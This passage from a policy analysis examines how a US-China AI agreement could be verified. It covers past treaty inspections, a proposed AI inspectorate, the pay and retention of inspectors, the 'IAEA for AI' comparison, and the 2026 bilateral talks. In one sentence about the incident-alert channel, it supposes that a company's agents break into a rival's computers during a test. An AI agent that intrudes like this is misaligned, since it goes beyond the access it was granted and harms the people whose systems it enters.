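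The INF inspections also gave each side a way to retaliate. If the Soviet Union had obstructed the American inspectors at Votkinsk, the United States could have obstructed the Soviet inspectors in Utah. The United States and China could hold each other to an AI agreement in the same way, since both have frontier developers. However, the country that was ahead would expect to lose more secrets than it gained, so it would have more reason to keep the inspections limited.

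Leaks are a particular problem for mutual inspection because the inspector's own side benefits from them. China and the United States would each be unlikely to prosecute their own engineers for bringing home training methods from the other's companies. The country whose secret leaked could expel inspectors or end the agreement, but it could not undo the leak.

### Who inspected under past treaties

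The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it held a two-day research event with about 60 participants, where two teams used the database to study who carries out inspections. Both teams analysed 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance, from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties in the data, while *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 31 agreements. The teams' other figures match.

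Andersson Sundén and colleagues sorted the mechanisms by type of inspector. States may inspect each other, a treaty may create a new organisation to do it, or a treaty may give the job to an organisation that already exists. The team then compared agreements between two states with agreements among more than two. Converted from percentages into numbers, the results are:

| Who inspects | Two-state agreements | Agreements among more states |
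|---|---|---|
| The states themselves | 58 | 20 |
| An international organisation | 3 | 18 |
| Total mechanisms | 61 | 38 |

Organisations carry out the inspections in about 5% of the mechanisms in two-state agreements and 47% of those in larger ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating many mutual inspections. If each of the OPCW's 193 member states inspected all the others, there would be 37,056 pairings of inspector and inspected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral organisation's findings as political, and conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate.

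That conclusion is less well supported than it sounds. Even in the larger agreements, states did the inspecting themselves in slightly more than half of the mechanisms. AI would also produce far fewer pairings of inspecting and inspected states than chemical weapons, because so few countries build frontier models. If only two of 193 states had frontier developers and every state wanted to inspect them, there would be 384 pairings. Companies still could not host nearly that many, but a few trusted states could inspect on behalf of the rest.

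An agreement between only the United States and China would resemble the treaties in the first column, almost all of which use mutual inspection. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments oversee laboratories bilaterally under near-term agreements, while diplomats prepare for an international inspectorate later.

Organisations run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but they are responsible for 9 of the 13 procedures for challenging a suspected violator. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when states are adversaries. But the database records what treaties allow, not how often inspectors use each procedure. No state had requested an OPCW challenge inspection by the end of 2024.

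Organisations are also more likely to get access to a whole area, while states inspecting each other more often examine particular items in depth. An AI inspector might need both kinds of access, to search a company for undeclared models and to study any it finds.

Data of this kind can show which arrangements governments have been willing to sign, but not which ones worked, because neither team reports how often inspectors caught cheating, how often states refused them or how often they leaked information. A database of agreements also leaves out failed negotiations, such as those over the biological weapons protocol, which may be a closer guide to AI than most of the successes. The 99 mechanisms are not independent evidence either, since each treaty contributes about three on average. The two-state treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues name were all agreements between Washington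 and Moscow about nuclear arms and missile defences, so the results may reflect how those two governments dealt with each other as much as any general rule about two-state treaties.

### An inspectorate with three layers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used their findings to design an AI treaty organisation, setting aside whether the United States and China would ever agree to one. They would model it partly on the OPCW, mainly because of its experience with private industry, and partly on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors for nuclear explosions through a network of 337 facilities.

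A monitoring network would do most of the work, collecting data on electricity use, chip exports and traffic to cloud computing services, as well as any data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would make routine visits to the largest facilities, and would also visit sites if the network detected something odd or a member state asked them to. The third layer would be a right to challenge a suspected violator with an inspection. An unexplained pattern of computing would trigger this inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. The team argues that states tend not to accuse a violator who has a powerful ally.

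The emphasis on remote monitoring also comes from the database, in which organisations use it at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Organisations can afford to install permanent cameras, seals and sensors and run them for decades. For AI, remote monitoring also reveals little about a model, since a device such as an electricity meter cannot copy a training recipe.

The network also cannot show what the electricity was used for. A company might use the same chips to train a model for doctors one month and a model for hackers the next. The network could detect a large undeclared data centre, or a declared one using more electricity than its owner reported, but someone would still have to examine the models.

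Automatic triggers could produce a great many unnecessary inspections. Suppose the network checks 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly flags 1% of the results. It would raise

1,000 × 12 × 0.01 = 120 false alarms a year.

If one company a year was hiding a training run, and the network caught it, inspectors would find a violation on only 1 visit in 121. Those 121 visits a year would be a lot of work for an organisation the size of the OPCW, which carries out about 200 industry inspections a year. Each false alarm would also expose an innocent company's secrets to outsiders. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms but miss more cheats, and whoever set them would have great influence over who got inspected.

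Some of the network's data would come from the governments under suspicion. A state could delay or falsify its electricity figures, so other states would want to check them with their own satellites and signals intelligence, which arms control experts call national technical means. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in several treaties not to interfere with each other's national technical means. All ten such promises in the database, and all seven bans on concealment, come from agreements between two states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want similar promises in a treaty with many members, and acknowledge that this would be new.

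The design does not specify who would appoint inspectors, whether a state or a company could refuse one, or who would punish a leak. The team lists staffing and access among its open questions. If the new organisation copied the OPCW here, states but not companies could refuse inspectors, and its director would deal with leaks.

Letting states refuse inspectors could do more harm to this organisation than to the OPCW. Suppose it employed 100 inspectors, 40 American, 30 Chinese and 30 from elsewhere, and never sent anyone to inspect their own country. If the United States refused all the Chinese inspectors and China refused all the Americans, the same 30 people would have to inspect both countries, which have most of the world's frontier developers. The organisation could limit the harm by capping the number of refusals or by barring states from refusing a whole nationality, but either rule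 would require both countries to admit people they suspected of spying.

### Paying and keeping inspectors

An AI inspectorate would have trouble hiring people good enough to catch a frontier developer cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the annual pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000. They estimate that a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, about 4 to 37 times as much. Chemical weapons inspectors also have fewer private employers to move to than AI inspectors would.

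Matching industry pay would be expensive. Paying a hundred inspectors at the bottom of the industry range would cost $50 million a year, roughly half of the OPCW's budget, and the OPCW already struggles to collect what its members owe. Governments would also find it awkward to pay an inspector several times as much as the organisation's head.

Some engineers would accept a lower salary for a job they thought important, and METR and Apollo Research have recruited capable evaluators without offering them shares in a frontier company. But an international organisation would have to compete for staff with METR and Apollo as well as with the developers, and it would probably hire more slowly than any of them.

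Keeping inspectors may be as hard as hiring them. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years' service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this has caused a loss of expertise that an AI organisation should avoid. The same limit at an AI organisation would also spread secrets more widely. If it had 100 posts, at least 14 people would leave in an average year, and after ten years there would be more than 140 former inspectors. Many of them would have inspected several competing companies, which would also be their most likely new employers.

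The organisation could make its inspectors wait before joining a developer, as OpenAI's rules do for its assessors. AI changes so quickly that most of the secrets an inspector had learned might be worthless after two years. Much of the inspector's own knowledge would also be out of date, so few people might apply for the job unless the organisation paid them during the wait.

Governments and companies could lend experts instead, as governments did for UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq. Borrowed experts would bring recent knowledge and cost the organisation little. But they would also bring the problem that discredited UNSCOM, because someone on loan from an American intelligence agency or a Chinese laboratory would return to an employer with an obvious interest in what they had seen.

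### Is an "IAEA for AI" a bad comparison?

Policymakers, AI executives and engineers have often discussed an "IAEA for AI", and critics have often dismissed the idea. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, summarises the usual objections, which are that AI differs from the nuclear case in the technology, in what anybody could enforce, and in the role of states. She examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and considers whether each could work for AI, but takes no side on whether to create such a body.

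The technological objection is that inspectors can measure uranium but can't measure how dangerous an AI model is. Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise a version of this, noting that a chemical inspector can check whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector has to judge whether an ability is dangerous. Two competent inspectors might disagree about that.

Nuclear technology has peaceful and military uses too, and the IAEA exists because of that. The IAEA copes because the step from one use to the other leaves physical traces, such as the level of enrichment or a missing quantity of material. Something similar is possible for AI hardware. Krawec suggests that developers or data centre operators could file confidential lists of their chips and other equipment, modelled on the inventories of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. An inspector could then calculate

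chips unaccounted for = (last count + deliveries − removals) − current count.

If a data centre had 50,000 chips, received 10,000, removed 2,000 and now has 57,400, then 600 are missing and the operator has to explain where they went. This check detects missing chips, but an operator could account for every chip while using them to train a model that the treaty banned.

Krawec judged each tool by its technical difficulty, the cooperation it needs, political support and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail:

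| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A collection of model announcements, research papers, patents and shipping records | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Voluntary reports by developers on incidents, computing use and outside audits | Medium |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Compulsory, confidential inventory of data centre hardware | Low |

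The database rates highest because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific articles and social media posts automatically, and analysts then confirm or discard each item. The hardware inventory rates lowest because it needs a central body that can compel developers to file it, and no such body exists. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but it makes sense that the tools that are easiest to introduce use information that is already public or that companies choose to release. These tools therefore do the least to settle disputes about secrets.

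Another objection, that AI belongs to companies while the IAEA deals with states, is fairly weak. The OPCW inspects thousands of private factories through agreements with their governments, and an AI treaty could allow similar inspections.

A more serious difficulty is that an AI inspectorate would have to begin with the leading states, because they have the most dangerous models, whereas the IAEA inspects the nuclear powers only lightly. The INF Treaty shows that leading powers can accept intrusive inspection of their most important weapons, but the two governments were inspecting each other and had agreed to destroy the weapons they were counting.

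The speed of AI development may be the best reason to doubt the comparison. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. They estimate that AI abilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an inspectorate would have to revise its procedures continually. The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol about six years after discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. AI would go through 3 to 12 cycles in that time. A treaty could let the organisation's staff update technical procedures without a new negotiation, but states would then be agreeing to inspections whose details they had not seen.

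The objections are therefore strongest against an inspectorate that certifies models as safe, and much weaker against one that counts chips, collects public information and keeps developers' confidential declarations. The second kind would be useful, for example in showing that nobody had built a huge secret data centre, but many people who call for an "IAEA for AI" expect more than that.

### National evaluators who share their conclusions

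Countries could avoid admitting foreign inspectors if each tested its own developers' models and shared the results. American and Chinese evaluators, for example, would agree on what to test for, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Each would then test its own country's models and send the other a short statement of whether a model had passed or failed.

Each government would appoint its own evaluators, and the other country would have no say over them. National law would determine whether a developer could refuse an evaluation. Developers in the United States can refuse, because they submit models to the government's testing centre voluntarily. Evaluators could see anything their own law allowed, and foreigners would see only the conclusion. National courts could punish leaks more easily than under any other arrangement, because the evaluator, the company and the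 court would all be in one country.

The weakness of a national evaluator is that nobody outside the country can check its results. A government that wanted its companies to win contracts abroad could approve a model that had failed. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt a favourable result from the American centre, which no longer publishes its safety reports, and American officials would have similar doubts about a Chinese evaluator.

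Countries could test each other's honesty on models that anyone can examine. If a Chinese developer published a model's weights, American evaluators could run the agreed tests themselves and compare results with the Chinese evaluator. A series of matching results would show that the Chinese evaluator was competent and had been honest when others could check. It would be weaker evidence about secret models, because a government might report truthfully on public models and lie about secret ones. Secure hardware that runs an agreed test without revealing the model could provide stronger evidence about secret models, if both governments trusted the hardware.

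The arrangements differ most in what foreigners get to see:

| | Musk's suggestion | Inspectorate proposed by Andersson Sundén and colleagues | National evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints inspectors? | Not specified | Not specified | Each government |
| Can the inspected side refuse one? | Not specified | Not specified | Other states have no say; for developers it depends on national law |
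| What do inspectors see? | Rivals' unreleased models; depth not specified | Monitoring data and sites; depth not specified | Whatever national law allows; foreigners see only conclusions |
| Who punishes a leak? | Not specified | Not specified | National courts |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI risks in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Formal talks then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The two governments could cooperate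 on this without opening their own laboratories to inspectors.

On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The talks left out American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two sides had agreed to set up the channel and a regular dialogue, with another round due in November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese announcement). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

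The White House said that the American and Chinese leaders had both accepted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official statements, and the Chinese one still refers to "AI". The difference would matter much more for an inspection treaty than for a telephone line, because a treaty's definitions decide which models and companies inspectors may examine.

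An alert channel also requires much less openness than an inspection, because each side decides what to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese company's computers during a test, the US government might regard it as a serious incident or as a private matter between two businesses.

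In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest step towards national evaluators who share conclusions, because the two sides would share methods but neither has so far promised to share results.

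The American government wants to reduce some risks without slowing its own companies. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An international inspectorate would be hard to create without such global rules.

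After the September agreement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). China would have more allies in the United Nations than in a two-sided negotiation. But Guo did not propose letting UN inspectors into Chinese laboratories, and general support for the United Nations does not commit China to doing so.

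The Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in May that China would not accept "frameworks defined unilaterally by the US" for assessing risks, reviewing technology or checking compliance. She was open to a reciprocal exchange of incident reports and model-testing methods between the two countries. She also wanted developing countries to help govern AI, and warned against using security as a reason to restrict open models or scientific exchange. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested narrow technical exchanges, including on safety evaluation. aisafetychina cautions that these views are not government policy, although they help shape the debate in China.

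Cai's objection would apply most directly if American evaluators wrote the tests, set the pass mark and applied both to Chinese models. Musk's suggestion might satisfy her demand for reciprocity, since companies on both sides would examine and be examined, but it would leave out developing countries. An international inspectorate could include them, as long as the United States did not write the rules alone.

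The latest result of the talks came at Shenzhen, where, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no arrangement for checking this. An inspector would struggle to check it anyway, because a commander who takes two seconds to approve each target a computer suggests is only formally involved in the decision.

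Bessent added that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Earlier that week his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December. Tariffs appear to be the main unfinished business for that meeting.
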